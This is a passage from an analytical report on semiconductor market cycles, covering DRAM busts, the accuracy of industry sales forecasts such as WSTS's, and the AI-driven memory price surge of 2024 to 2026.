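| 2008–2009 | World recession | DRAM sold below cash cost | Industry up 21% in 2009 | Down 18% in 2009 |
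| 2010–2011 | More supply, price-sensitive phone makers | Contract price down 46% in 2010 | Industry up 47%, then 51% | Up 40%, then down 3% |
| 2019 | New supply, slower cloud purchases | Micron's revenue down 23% | Probably steady or up | Down 7% |
| 2022–2023 | Excess stocks after the pandemic | Micron's DRAM revenue down 51% | Industry output down, demand up about 5% | Down 14% in 2023 |

Until 2023, memory busts mainly cut prices. Buyers received more bits each year, even when makers were losing a lot of money. The evidence for this pattern is weaker for chips in general, because silicon area fell substantially in 2001 and 2009, and most other chips don't gain capacity as quickly as memory did.

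Slower growth explains much of the change in 2023. DRAM bit volume grew by an average of 67% a year from 1995 to 2005 and by 43% a year over the following decade, according to IC Insights. By 2023 Micron expected demand to grow by only about 15% a year in the long run. A bust that takes 20 percentage points off growth would leave volume rising by 47% if it normally grew by 67%, but falling by about 5% if it normally grew by 15%.

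The two worst years for volume look more alike when each is compared with its trend. In 2009 bit volume ended about 15% below a 43% growth path (1.21 ÷ 1.43 = 0.85). In 2023 production ended at least 13% below a 15% growth path, assuming it did not grow, and purchases ended about 9% below. But the 2009 shortfall equals less than six months of growth at 43% a year, while the 2023 production shortfall equals a year or more of growth at 15%. A modern memory bust can therefore delay physical supply for longer than an old one, even if the percentage shortfall is no larger.

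### From twenty makers to three

Busts also determined which companies survived. Dataquest's tables for 1997 list 20 companies that shipped 4-megabit DRAM, and the largest, Mosel Vitelic of Taiwan, shipped only 9% of the units. Patel and colleagues count a similar number of significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s, around fifteen in the 2000s and early 2010s, and three or four today. A company that ran short of cash in a glut couldn't afford the next process node. Its cost per bit stayed high while its rivals' costs fell, which left it weaker in the next glut.

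Many of the companies in Dataquest's list are now part of other companies. Hyundai and LG Semicon combined their memory businesses in what is now SK Hynix. NEC and Hitachi merged theirs to form Elpida, which Micron bought out of bankruptcy. Tan and Mathews (2010), in *Cyclical industrial dynamics*, found that the chip industry as a whole becomes more concentrated during downturns. They also found that its investment rises and falls with the cycle, although companies that invested against the cycle did well afterwards.

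The remaining makers may have cut output so sharply in 2023 because each now has more influence over the price. A company with 9% of the market that cuts its output by a third removes only 3% of supply, while one with 30% removes 10%. But the same three companies already dominated DRAM in 2019, when volume seems to have held up, so concentration can't be the whole explanation. Concentration also didn't prevent Micron from losing half its DRAM revenue.

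### Removing the trend

Busts from different decades are hard to compare because the industry has grown so much. A year of flat sales was a serious disappointment in the 1990s but would have been less remarkable in the 2010s. In *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries*, Tan and Mathews (2007) tried to solve this by measuring how far worldwide chip sales had deviated from their trend since 1976.

They adjusted quarterly sales for inflation and seasonal patterns, smoothed out irregular movements and took natural logarithms. Then they calculated the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in the study of business cycles. If y is the logarithm of sales and τ is the trend, the filter chooses the values of τ that minimise

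Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum keeps the trend close to actual sales. The second penalises changes in the trend's growth rate, so a larger λ gives a smoother trend. Economists conventionally set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. Subtracting the trend from sales leaves the cycle. Tan and Mathews marked the cycle's peaks and troughs, and required every upturn and downturn to last at least three quarters.

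| Upturn | Quarters | Rise against trend | Downturn that followed | Quarters | Fall against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 1977 – Q2 1980 | 11 | 33% | Q2 1980 – Q1 1983 | 11 | 58% |
| Q1 1983 – Q3 1984 | 6 | 73% | Q3 1984 – Q4 1985 | 5 | 53% |
| Q4 1985 – Q4 1988 | 12 | 30% | Q4 1988 – Q2 1992 | 14 | 33% |
| Q2 1992 – Q3 1995 | 13 | 42% | Q3 1995 – Q3 1998 | 12 | 41% |
| Q3 1998 – Q3 2000 | 8 | 49% | Q3 2000 – Q4 2001 | 5 | 63% |
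| Q4 2001 – Q2 2004 | 10 | 40% | – | – | – |
| Average | 10 | 44.5% | | 9.4 | 49.6% |

The averages for upturns differ from those Tan and Mathews printed because two entries in their table are swapped. The table lists the upturn of 1985 to 1988 as lasting 30 quarters with a rise of 12%, but their chart shows 12 quarters and 30%. The dates confirm the length, since the upturn ran from the fourth quarter of 1985 to the fourth quarter of 1988. The error carries through to the printed averages of 13 quarters and 41.5%.

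The correction also lowers the standard deviation of upturn lengths from 8.7 quarters in the printed table to 2.6. The figure for downturns is 4.2, so upturns varied less in length than downturns, not twice as much, although six examples are too few to establish this as a rule.

The 49.6% downturn is a difference in logarithms, so sales fell by about 39% relative to trend (e^−0.496 = 0.61), not by half. The actual fall in sales was smaller because the trend was rising. If the trend grew by 10% a year, it would gain about 25% over 9.4 quarters, and sales would end the average downturn 24% below their peak (0.61 × 1.25 = 0.76).

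Simpler measures give much smaller numbers. Hutcheson's *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) counts 14 downturns since 1963, one every 4.4 years, with an average decline of 8% for chips and 20% for the equipment that makes them. It finds that downturns have become more frequent but less severe, especially after 2010, and warns against assuming that they will stay mild. An average for all chips also hides much of what happens in memory, as Micron's 2023 results show.

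Which bust counts as the worst depends partly on the method. IC Insights compared each year's growth with the average for its cycle and concluded that the 1996 to 1998 downturn was the deepest, while Tan and Mathews concluded that the one that began in 2000 was. The number of cycles also depends on the dating rule. Tan and Mathews found six cycles using a minimum phase of three quarters, but would have found ten in the same data with a minimum of five months.

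The study also applied the method to PCs and found an average downturn of 18.5%. Chips swing far more than PCs, as the bullwhip effect predicts. But memory prices could explain some of the difference, because the study measures chip sales in dollars.

### Looking for an early warning

Tan and Mathews compared turning points in chip sales and chip prices. Sales turned first seven times, by an average of 2.7 quarters, and prices turned first five times, by an average of 4.4 quarters. The two turned together four times. Sales tended to lead before the 1990s and prices afterwards, so forecasters could not have relied on either as an early signal throughout.

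Capacity was more consistent, turning after sales all six times between 1994 and 2004, with an average delay of 2.4 quarters. That delay is too short for companies to have waited for sales to rise before ordering a fab, so they must have invested based on forecasts. Even so, their spending peaked in 1984, 1988, 1995 and 2000, the same years as sales and just before each downturn.

Tan (2011), in *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector*, found a clearer sequence in which changes in capacity utilization (the share of existing capacity in use) come before changes in sales, which in turn lead to changes in price. This is compatible with the earlier result on capacity, because factories fill up before the extra chips reach customers, while new factories open later. The finding that sales change before prices fits less well with the earlier study, in which prices began to turn first.

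Tan's sequence comes from Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another but can't establish that the first causes the second. The tests rely on a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. In the 2007 version, Tan and Mathews used five variables and five past quarters of each, so they had to estimate 26 numbers in each equation, including a constant. Their data covered 40 quarters, but the first five served only as past values, which left 35 observations for each equation.

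With so little to spare, such a model can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Its results also look unstable. The share of forecast error in chip sales that it attributes to the wider economy jumps from 29% at six quarters ahead to 84% at eight. The general conclusion that the economy and chip capacity both matter is plausible, but those percentages deserve little weight.

Hutcheson puts more emphasis on demand. He finds that excessive investment correlates poorly with the severity of the next downturn, and that the trigger is always an unexpected change in demand, which long construction times then turn into a glut. In his data, every downturn followed a slowdown in the acceleration of world economic output. But that acceleration changes constantly, so similar slowdowns may also have occurred in many years when no downturn followed.

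Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2013), in *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles*, studied sales together with investment, inventories, equipment orders and share prices. They found separate long-run relationships for sales and for investment. In the short run, these variables often influenced each other. For example, higher sales can encourage investment, which can affect later sales. A forecaster therefore can't treat any one of them as an independent signal.

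In a second paper, *Semiconductor industry cycles* (2014), Aubry and Renou-Maissant compared forecasting methods by testing each model on data not used to estimate it. Bayesian models forecast better than both ordinary vector autoregressions and models that used only past sales. A Bayesian model starts from a simple assumption, such as that the next quarter will resemble the last, and departs from it only as far as the data justify. This helps most when a model has many coefficients and few observations, which was the weakness of the 2007 study.

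Aubry and Renou-Maissant recommend Markov-switching models for turning points. In these models, the industry moves between a few states, such as growth and contraction, and each state has an estimated probability. The estimates can give a company useful information before it commits money to a fab, but they are based on a small number of past switches between states.

### Could the cycles be an illusion?

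The Hodrick-Prescott filter will show cycles in data that have none. Suppose chip sales grew or shrank by a random amount each quarter, unrelated to earlier changes. Sales would sometimes drift upwards for a few years by chance. The filter would draw a smooth curve through the middle of the data, and sales would appear to swing around it. Partly for this reason, the econometrician James Hamilton has argued that economists should not use the filter at all.

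Those false cycles have a typical length. For a random series of this kind, the strength of the filtered swings at frequency ω is proportional to x³ ÷ (1 + 4λx²)², where x = 1 − cos ω, and it peaks at x = √(3 ÷ (4λ)). With λ at 1,600, the strongest swings last about 30 quarters, or seven and a half years, so an economist could easily mistake them for a slow industrial cycle.

When Tan and Mathews broke the real chip series down into regular waves, the strongest lasted four years. This is slight evidence that the cycle is not purely an illusion, but thirty years of data contain only seven or eight waves of that length, and a random series could produce the same result. The method gave an average amplitude of only 10.7%, or a swing of about 21% from top to bottom, though Tan and Mathews note that it usually underestimates real peaks and troughs.

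Prices and company accounts are better evidence that the cycles exist, because the cycles are visible in them without removing a trend. Micron sold memory below cost in 2001, DRAM buyers paid 47% more per bit in 2017, and Micron lost almost $6 billion in 2023. The filter's weaknesses mainly affect estimates of exactly when each cycle turned and how deep each downturn was.

They also make the filter much less useful in real time. Tan and Mathews estimated the trend for the third quarter of 2000 using sales from later years, including the crash. The low sales of 2001 pulled the trend down, which made sales in 2000 look further above it. An analyst at the time could have calculated the trend only from sales up to that quarter, so part of the boom would have looked like faster long-run growth.

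### What five downturns can support

The five complete downturns in Tan and Mathews' data lasted between 5 and 14 quarters. A conventional 95% confidence interval for their average length runs from about 4 to 15 quarters, even assuming the downturns were independent draws from the same distribution. That assumption is generous, and all five ended before 2002, when many more companies made DRAM and a new process node could increase output far more than it can today.

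The five intervals between peaks were just as irregular, ranging from 15 to 27 quarters, or from under four years to almost seven. A forecaster who expected the next peak after the average interval of 4.8 years would have predicted the 1995 peak almost two years too early, an error about as long as many of the downturns.

Deeper downturns did not last longer either. The two shortest lasted five quarters each and had falls of 53% and 63% against trend. The longest lasted 14 quarters and had the smallest fall, 33%. A sudden collapse in sales therefore gives little reason to expect a long slump.

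The record supports rough probabilities. Hutcheson's average of one downturn every 4.4 years implies a 37% chance that one will begin within any two years and a 68% chance within five, if the risk is the same every year. The theory of overbuilding suggests that the risk rises when prices are high and many fabs are under construction, but neither the theory nor five past downturns can show by how much.

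## How well the chip industry forecasts its own sales

No one can tell from past sales alone when the cycle will next turn, but chip companies can also see their own order books, contracts and factory plans. WSTS pools this knowledge in a forecast that analysts and governments quote widely. The forecast's track record gives an idea of how far ahead this inside knowledge helps predict sales.

### How WSTS makes a forecast

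Experts from the member companies meet twice a year, in May and November, and agree on a forecast for each type of chip. WSTS publishes the results around the start of June and December. In February and August it issues an update without another meeting. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market show continued growth in Q2 2025* (2025) explains that the update replaces the forecast for the latest quarter with actual sales and keeps the growth rates the experts had assumed for later quarters.

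Suppose the experts expect sales of 100 in the second quarter and growth of 5% in the third. If second-quarter sales turn out to be 110, the update applies the same 5% growth to that figure and raises the third-quarter forecast from 105 to 115.5. Nobody has reconsidered the growth rate, so a forecast published in August still depends on what the experts thought in May.

### One quarter ahead

Steinmeister and Pauly (2025), in *Human vs. Machines*, made what they believe is the first systematic check of these forecasts. They used monthly sales from as early as 1991 up to August 2023 for 110 overlapping product categories, from single chip types to the whole market. They compared WSTS's forecasts from the start of 2018 with those of eight statistical and machine-learning models and with the models' median. The comparison covered 11 expert forecasts and 12 updates.

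Each model saw only past sales in the category it was forecasting. Steinmeister and Pauly trained it on the data up to a given month, had it forecast the next three months, then moved forward and repeated the process. They left out neural networks, which usually need more data than these series contain. One of their main measures was the mean absolute percentage error:

error = average of |forecast − actual| ÷ actual

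The experts did better than every model that used the same official data. The best model's average percentage error was 1.09 times theirs, and the experts had the lowest error in almost half of the categories. WSTS's computed updates had about the same percentage errors as the best models, but SARIMA, a standard statistical model that extends recent trends and seasonal patterns, had a mean squared error 66% lower than the updates did. Squaring gives most of the weight to large errors in dollars, so SARIMA's advantage came mainly from a few very large categories.

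The result changed when the models also had sales for the first month of the quarter being forecast. SARIMA's percentage error was then 39% lower than the experts'. The experts meet about halfway through the first quarter they forecast, and WSTS publishes that quarter's first month of sales at the same time as the forecast. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the models had only two months left to predict instead of three. If errors in different months were unrelated, this alone would cut the mean squared error by a third. For the model with the lowest mean squared error, the error fell by about half, so the extra month also improved the forecasts for the other two months.

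| Average error, one quarter ahead | WSTS | Best model, same data | Best model, one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 4.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Logic | 4.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| All memory | 11.4% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| DRAM | 12.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Average of 110 categories | 8.4% | 8.8% | 5.1% |

The WSTS column combines expert forecasts and updates. The other columns flatter the models, because the best model differs from row to row and a forecaster would have had to choose one in advance. (The study lists categories by code, and the names of the middle three rows are inferred from the codes and the size of their sales.)

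Memory sales are much harder to predict than logic sales, even three months ahead and even for the people who sell memory. The forecast error for all chips combined is lower than for most categories because errors in different categories partly cancel out.

A forecast of AI progress usually looks two to five years ahead, 8 to 20 times as far as a one-quarter forecast. Sales in the coming quarter depend largely on orders that customers have already placed and chips that factories have already started, but neither exists yet for sales two years ahead. Steinmeister and Pauly list the short horizon among the limits of their study, and they tested only forecasts that gave a single figure rather than a range.

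### Four forecasts for 2026

In August 2025, WSTS forecast semiconductor sales of $800 billion for 2026. By December 2026, about 16 months later, its estimate for the year had risen to $1,803 billion, 2.25 times the earlier forecast.

| Published | 2026 sales | Growth in 2026 | Memory | Everything else | 2027 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $800bn | 10% | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | $975bn | 26% | $295bn | $681bn | – |
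| June 2026 | $1,511bn | 90% | $804bn | $707bn | $1,914bn |
| December 2026 | $1,803bn | 127% | $1,023bn | $780bn | $2,599bn |

The June figures come from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the December breakdown in *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026).

WSTS's forecast for 2026 looks too low partly because it started from too low a figure for 2025. In August 2025 WSTS expected sales of $728 billion for that year, and the actual figure was $796 billion, 9% higher. WSTS also underestimated growth. It expected 2026 sales to be 1.10 times those of 2025, but they are now on course to be 2.27 times, a multiple 2.06 times as large. Together, the two errors account for the whole miss, a factor of about 2.25 (1.09 × 2.06).

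WSTS already had results for three quarters of 2025 when it made its December 2025 forecast, but it still underestimated the year's sales by $23 billion. Memory chips accounted for $18 billion of the error. Memory sales were 9% above the forecast, while sales of all other chips were 1% above it. Memory prices were already rising faster than WSTS had allowed for.

Between December 2025 and June 2026, WSTS added $536 billion to its forecast for 2026, and 95% of the increase was in memory. By December it had added another $292 billion, 75% of it in memory. Over the year, the memory forecast grew to almost 3.5 times its original size, while the forecast for everything else rose by 15%. An error of 15% in one year is large compared with the errors in the one-quarter study, but far smaller than the error in memory. More than half of the increase outside memory came after June, mainly in logic.

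The June forecast was soon out of date. Chip sales reached $702 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). For the forecast to be right, second-half sales would have had to total $809 billion, or about $405 billion a quarter, which is less than the $417 billion sold in the second quarter. Sales instead rose to $518 billion in the third quarter, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026).

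The latest estimate for 2026 is much less likely to be far off, because about two-thirds of it consists of sales made by the end of September. To reach the estimate, fourth-quarter sales need to be about $583 billion, 13% more than in the third quarter. If they fall 10% short of $583 billion, the year's total will be only 3% below the estimate.

The forecast for 2027 has no such support. WSTS raised it by $685 billion, or 36%, between June and December 2026. Memory accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, a smaller share than in the revisions for 2026, because WSTS also raised its logic forecast sharply. EconoTimes reports that WSTS now expects nearly $700 billion in logic sales in 2027, up from $523 billion in the June forecast.

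### Forecasters who agree with each other

Other forecasters made the same mistake in 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report January 2026* (2026) forecast growth of more than 20% and sales just above $1 trillion. This was within a few per cent of WSTS's forecast a month earlier, and both were about $800 billion too low. The gap between the two forecasts therefore greatly understated the uncertainty.

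The agreement continued through the year. In April, IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected non-memory chip sales of $694 billion, 2% below WSTS's June figure and 11% below its December one. In August, Gartner forecast growth of 92% for the whole market, to about $1.55 trillion. It had raised its memory forecast from $633 billion in April to $837 billion. In September, *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T* (Tsai, 2026) gave a forecast from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, of 109% growth, which implies a total of about $1.66 trillion. The Gartner and DIGITIMES totals were 14% and 8% below WSTS's December estimate, although the first half's results were already available.

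These firms study the same company reports and see each other's forecasts, so they probably share assumptions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

Such errors were smaller in calmer years, but still considerable. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) compared Gartner's and IDC's projections for 2018 to 2021 with actual revenue. The firms made their projections in the middle of the year they were forecasting, but still missed by $30 billion to $40 billion a year, or roughly 5 to 10% of sales.

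Kanungo and colleagues conclude that forecasting has limits and that chipmakers should design products that can serve more than one group of customers. In their model, such designs recover nearly half of the profit lost to swings in supply and demand. Better knowledge of how the market behaves helps less than most of the design changes they tested. The model is simplified and represents a company selling processors in three sizes, so these results may not apply to memory chips.

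### Missed busts

Forecasters have also overestimated sales. In late 2000, after a year of 37% growth, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, expected sales to grow by another 22% in 2001, but they fell by 32%. WSTS's errors in the downturns of 2019 and 2023 were smaller.

| Year | Forecast the previous autumn | Expected change | Actual sales | Actual change | Actual ÷ forecast |
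|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $249bn | +22% | $139bn | −32% | 0.56 |
| 2019 | $490bn | +3% | $412bn | −12% | 0.84 |
| 2023 | $557bn | −4% | $527bn | −8% | 0.95 |
| 2026 | $975bn | +26% | $1,803bn (estimate) | +127% | 1.85 |

The error for 2023 was small in large part because the forecast was made after the downturn had begun. By November 2022 memory prices had been falling for months, and WSTS had already changed its forecast from growth to decline. In June 2022 it had expected 2023 sales of $680 billion, which was 29% too high. Forecasting is much easier after a turn in the cycle than before it, and most long-range forecasts cover at least one turn that hasn't happened yet.

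In all four years, the actual change was more extreme than the forecast. This can happen even when the forecaster's judgement is sound. If an analyst thinks that sales are equally likely to grow by 30% or shrink by 10%, the average forecast is growth of 10%, which will be wrong whichever happens. Readers can easily mistake that average for the likely outcome when a press release gives a single figure for each year.

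### Where the errors are largest

Memory chips accounted for most of the forecast error in 2019, 2023 and 2026. WSTS expected memory sales to stay roughly level in 2019, but they fell by about a third. It expected them to fall 17% in 2023, and they fell 29%. Errors one quarter ahead are also largest for memory, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few extreme years.

One exception is the June 2024 forecast in WSTS (2024), which put that year's sales at $611 billion. They reached $631 billion. The forecast for memory was nearly right, at 77% growth against an actual 79%. But logic sales grew by 21% instead of the expected 11%, which accounts for about $18 billion of the $20 billion shortfall. Logic includes AI processors, so in this case the forecasters underestimated demand for the chips that matter most for compute.

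The 2001 forecast was wrong about much more than memory. Chipmakers also bought far less silicon that year, so the forecast missed on physical volume as well as prices. A large sales error can therefore reflect a collapse in demand, not just a harmless error about memory prices.

Turning points explain why forecasters missed the busts, but not why they got 2026 wrong. Sales had already grown by 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, and forecasters correctly expected them to keep growing but misjudged how fast. Errors seem to be largest when the growth rate changes abruptly, whether or not the market changes direction.

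Longer-term forecasts have also underestimated how fast sales would grow. TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026) notes that analysts had for years expected sales to reach $1 trillion around 2030. From the 2024 level, that would have required growth of 8% a year and put 2026 sales at about $735 billion. WSTS now expects non-memory chips alone to bring in more than that, so higher memory prices only partly explain the error. The expected date for reaching $2 trillion moved forward even faster. In July 2026, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026) discussed a market of more than $2 trillion by the end of the decade. Five months later, WSTS forecast $2.6 trillion for 2027.

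### How wide a range should be

One way to set a range for a longer forecast is to scale up the one-quarter error. If errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 4.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.5% (4.4 ÷ 0.8). If each quarter adds an unrelated error of this size, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of quarters. A 90% range would then extend a factor of 1.3 above and below the forecast after two years, and a factor of 1.5 after five.

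This range is far too narrow. On the same assumptions, the August 2025 forecast for 2026 was wrong by about six standard deviations, which should practically never happen. The assumption that errors are unrelated is wrong because surprises in this industry persist. A shortage that raises prices in one quarter usually raises them in the next.

Past misses give a more realistic range. Since 2001, the year-ahead forecasts for two years, 2001 and 2026, have been wrong by a factor of about 1.8. Sales did not change enough in any other year to make such an error likely. Two such years in 26 suggest a chance of about 15% that a two-year forecast will include at least one, and 33% for a five-year forecast. Because 15% is more than the 10% of outcomes that a 90% range should leave out, the range for total chip sales two years ahead should run from roughly half the central forecast to roughly double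 it. Two cases are very weak evidence for an exact probability, but they are enough to rule out a range of 20 or 30%.

It is less clear how much wider the range should be at five years. A boom and a bust can partly cancel out, but an error in the long-run growth rate compounds. If sales grow five percentage points faster than expected each year, they will be more than a quarter above the forecast after five years. The trillion-dollar forecasts contained this type of error, so a five-year range should be at least as wide as a two-year one.

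These ranges are for revenue. Someone forecasting how many AI chips the industry will deliver can avoid much of the error by predicting volumes and memory prices separately. The 15% revision for everything except memory in 2026 suggests that the remaining error may be much smaller in a boom, but the 2001 crash shows that it can be far larger in a bust.

The range around a forecast can also be asymmetrical. WSTS forecasts sales of $2.6 trillion for 2027, and after a year in which sales have more than doubled, the larger risk is that this is too high. It would be too high by a factor of 1.8 if sales fell 20% from 2026, to $1.44 trillion, and sales fell by more than 20% in 2001. For the forecast to be too low by the same factor, sales would have to reach $4.7 trillion, which would mean even faster growth than in 2026.

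## The memory shortage of 2024 to 2026 and the dispute over what follows

Forecasters misjudged 2026 mainly because they didn't foresee how expensive memory would become. The shortage that raised prices began with AI chips and spread to ordinary servers, laptops and phones. Analysts disagree about when it will end and whether a glut will follow, as it did after earlier shortages.

### From packaging to HBM

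In late 2024 and early 2025, advanced packaging limited the supply of AI chips more than memory did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the limit during 2025 as the four companies moved to chips that carry more of it. By the second half of the year, they were taking nearly all the HBM supply. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

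The four designers spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. A separate Epoch AI analysis breaks the spending down by component. The ranges in brackets show how much each share could change if that component cost less or more than estimated.

| Share of component cost | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
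|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Memory's share probably did rise. Epoch AI's wider ranges, 42–62% and 54–73%, overlap, but Epoch calculates them by assuming that the estimates for memory are wrong in one direction while those for every other component are wrong in the other.

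These data end in 2025, before the steepest price increases. If HBM prices then rose 50% and nothing else changed, component costs would rise by almost a third and memory's share of them would reach 72%.

### How the shortage reached ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, and Micron estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. If a company moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%, the HBM adds back about 3%, and its total output of bits falls by almost 7%.

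AI companies' demand for HBM grew very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped, the rate at which their HBM can move data, grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. The quantity of memory grew more slowly, because newer HBM is also faster. Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimate that servers now account for 60 to 70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the AI boom (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*).

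By June 2026 the shortage covered virtually every type of memory, Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*. This was partly because wafers had moved to HBM and partly because AI companies had begun to buy far more ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, run much of their work on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use standard memory. The research firm Counterpoint finds that AI data centres now have two AI chips for each CPU, down from four, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks also has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

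HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. Revenue from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, rose sixfold, and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power type in phones, rose almost fivefold.

Ordinary memory may now bring in more money per wafer than HBM. Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price at $1.90 per gigabit and expects HBM4, the newest generation, to approach $4, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. A wafer that yields three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM would bring in $5.70 from DRAM for every $4 from HBM. This comparison is rough, because the $1.90 average includes some HBM, and ordinary DRAM and HBM cost different amounts to make. Still, AI chip designers may have to pay more just to keep their current supply of wafers. The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between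 $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

### Almost five times the revenue

According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. News reports often cite this increase alongside a rise of about 4% in bit shipments, but that rise is from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026).

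Shipment growth over the full year was probably higher, since Micron expected the industry's supply to increase by a little over 20% in 2026. The average price must have risen 3.9-fold if shipments rose by 20% (4.69 ÷ 1.20), or 4.5-fold if they rose by only 4%. In both cases, higher prices account for most of the extra revenue.

Counterpoint's NAND flash figures do cover the same period. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose by about 400% over the year and bit shipments by 14%, which implies that the average price rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level. Part of that increase came from a change in what companies sold. SK Hynix shipped about as many bits as in the previous quarter, but its average price rose by more than 20% as it sold more high-value drives for data centres.

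TrendForce's figures show that DRAM revenue grew quickly during the year. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) gives the first-quarter figure, and its *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure. The other two can be calculated from the reported growth rates.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $54bn | – |
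| Q1 2026 | $97bn | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $155bn | +59% |
| Q3 2026 | $193bn | +24.5% |

Contract prices of conventional DRAM rose by 93 to 98% in the first quarter. TrendForce expected a rise of 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter.

### Phones and PCs

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures that TechRadar takes from Fortune. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, so the cost of its memory rose from about $70 to $384. Few laptop buyers will pay an extra $300 for the same machine. AI data centre owners have much more reason to pay, because their expensive processors can't run without memory.

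Phone makers have raised prices and sold fewer phones. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026 and the average price to rise by 27.6% to $581, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026). Buyers would then spend about 6% more in total (0.833 × 1.276 = 1.06). IDC cut its shipment forecast sharply as memory prices rose. In December 2025 it expected a decline of about 1%, and in February 2026 about 13%. In late March, Jefferies forecast a steeper fall of 31% over the next 12 months.

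Samsung both sells memory and uses it in its own devices. It reported a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, while its mobile and network division made a loss. In the United States, carmakers, medical device manufacturers, retailers and telecommunications companies asked the government in June to act on the shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

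Phone and PC makers would probably buy more memory if prices fell, which would reduce a glut. But some are already designing products that need less memory, and they may not reverse those changes quickly.

### The case for a longer cycle

Those who expect high prices to last point first to the small number of suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%. The next largest supplier, China's CXMT, took 9%. CXMT sells mostly cheaper memory, so its share of bits produced is probably larger than its share of revenue, and CSIS's estimate that the three leaders account for more than 90% of production looks too high.

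So few companies make memory that each knows a large expansion would lower its own prices. Soo Kyoum Kim, an analyst at IDC, argues that they have learned from earlier busts and are deliberately holding back on expansion, according to Kiplinger's *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*. They also get fewer extra bits from each new process node than they once did, so they are less likely to create a glut by accident unless they build new fabs.

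AI and cloud companies are signing unusually long agreements with memory makers. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that these agreements last three to five years and tie up as much as 70% of the makers' capacity. Micron has added "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it doesn't want the chips. If these terms hold, buyers will bear part of the loss when demand falls, and memory makers will have steadier income to pay for new fabs.

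Suppliers expect the market to stay tight into 2028 or beyond. Chen Li-bai, the chairman of the memory module maker Adata, expects the shortage to last another decade, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*. His forecast deserves little weight, because Adata benefits if customers believe it and buy sooner at higher prices, and no one in the industry has a record of forecasting memory prices ten years ahead.

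Demand from AI could also have raised the normal level of memory prices without ending the cycle. Vellante (2026) argues in *Micron's memory boom* that a structural change and a strong cycle can coexist. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, expects a downturn in 2029 but thinks prices will stay above their level before the AI boom.

### The case for the same cycle on a larger scale

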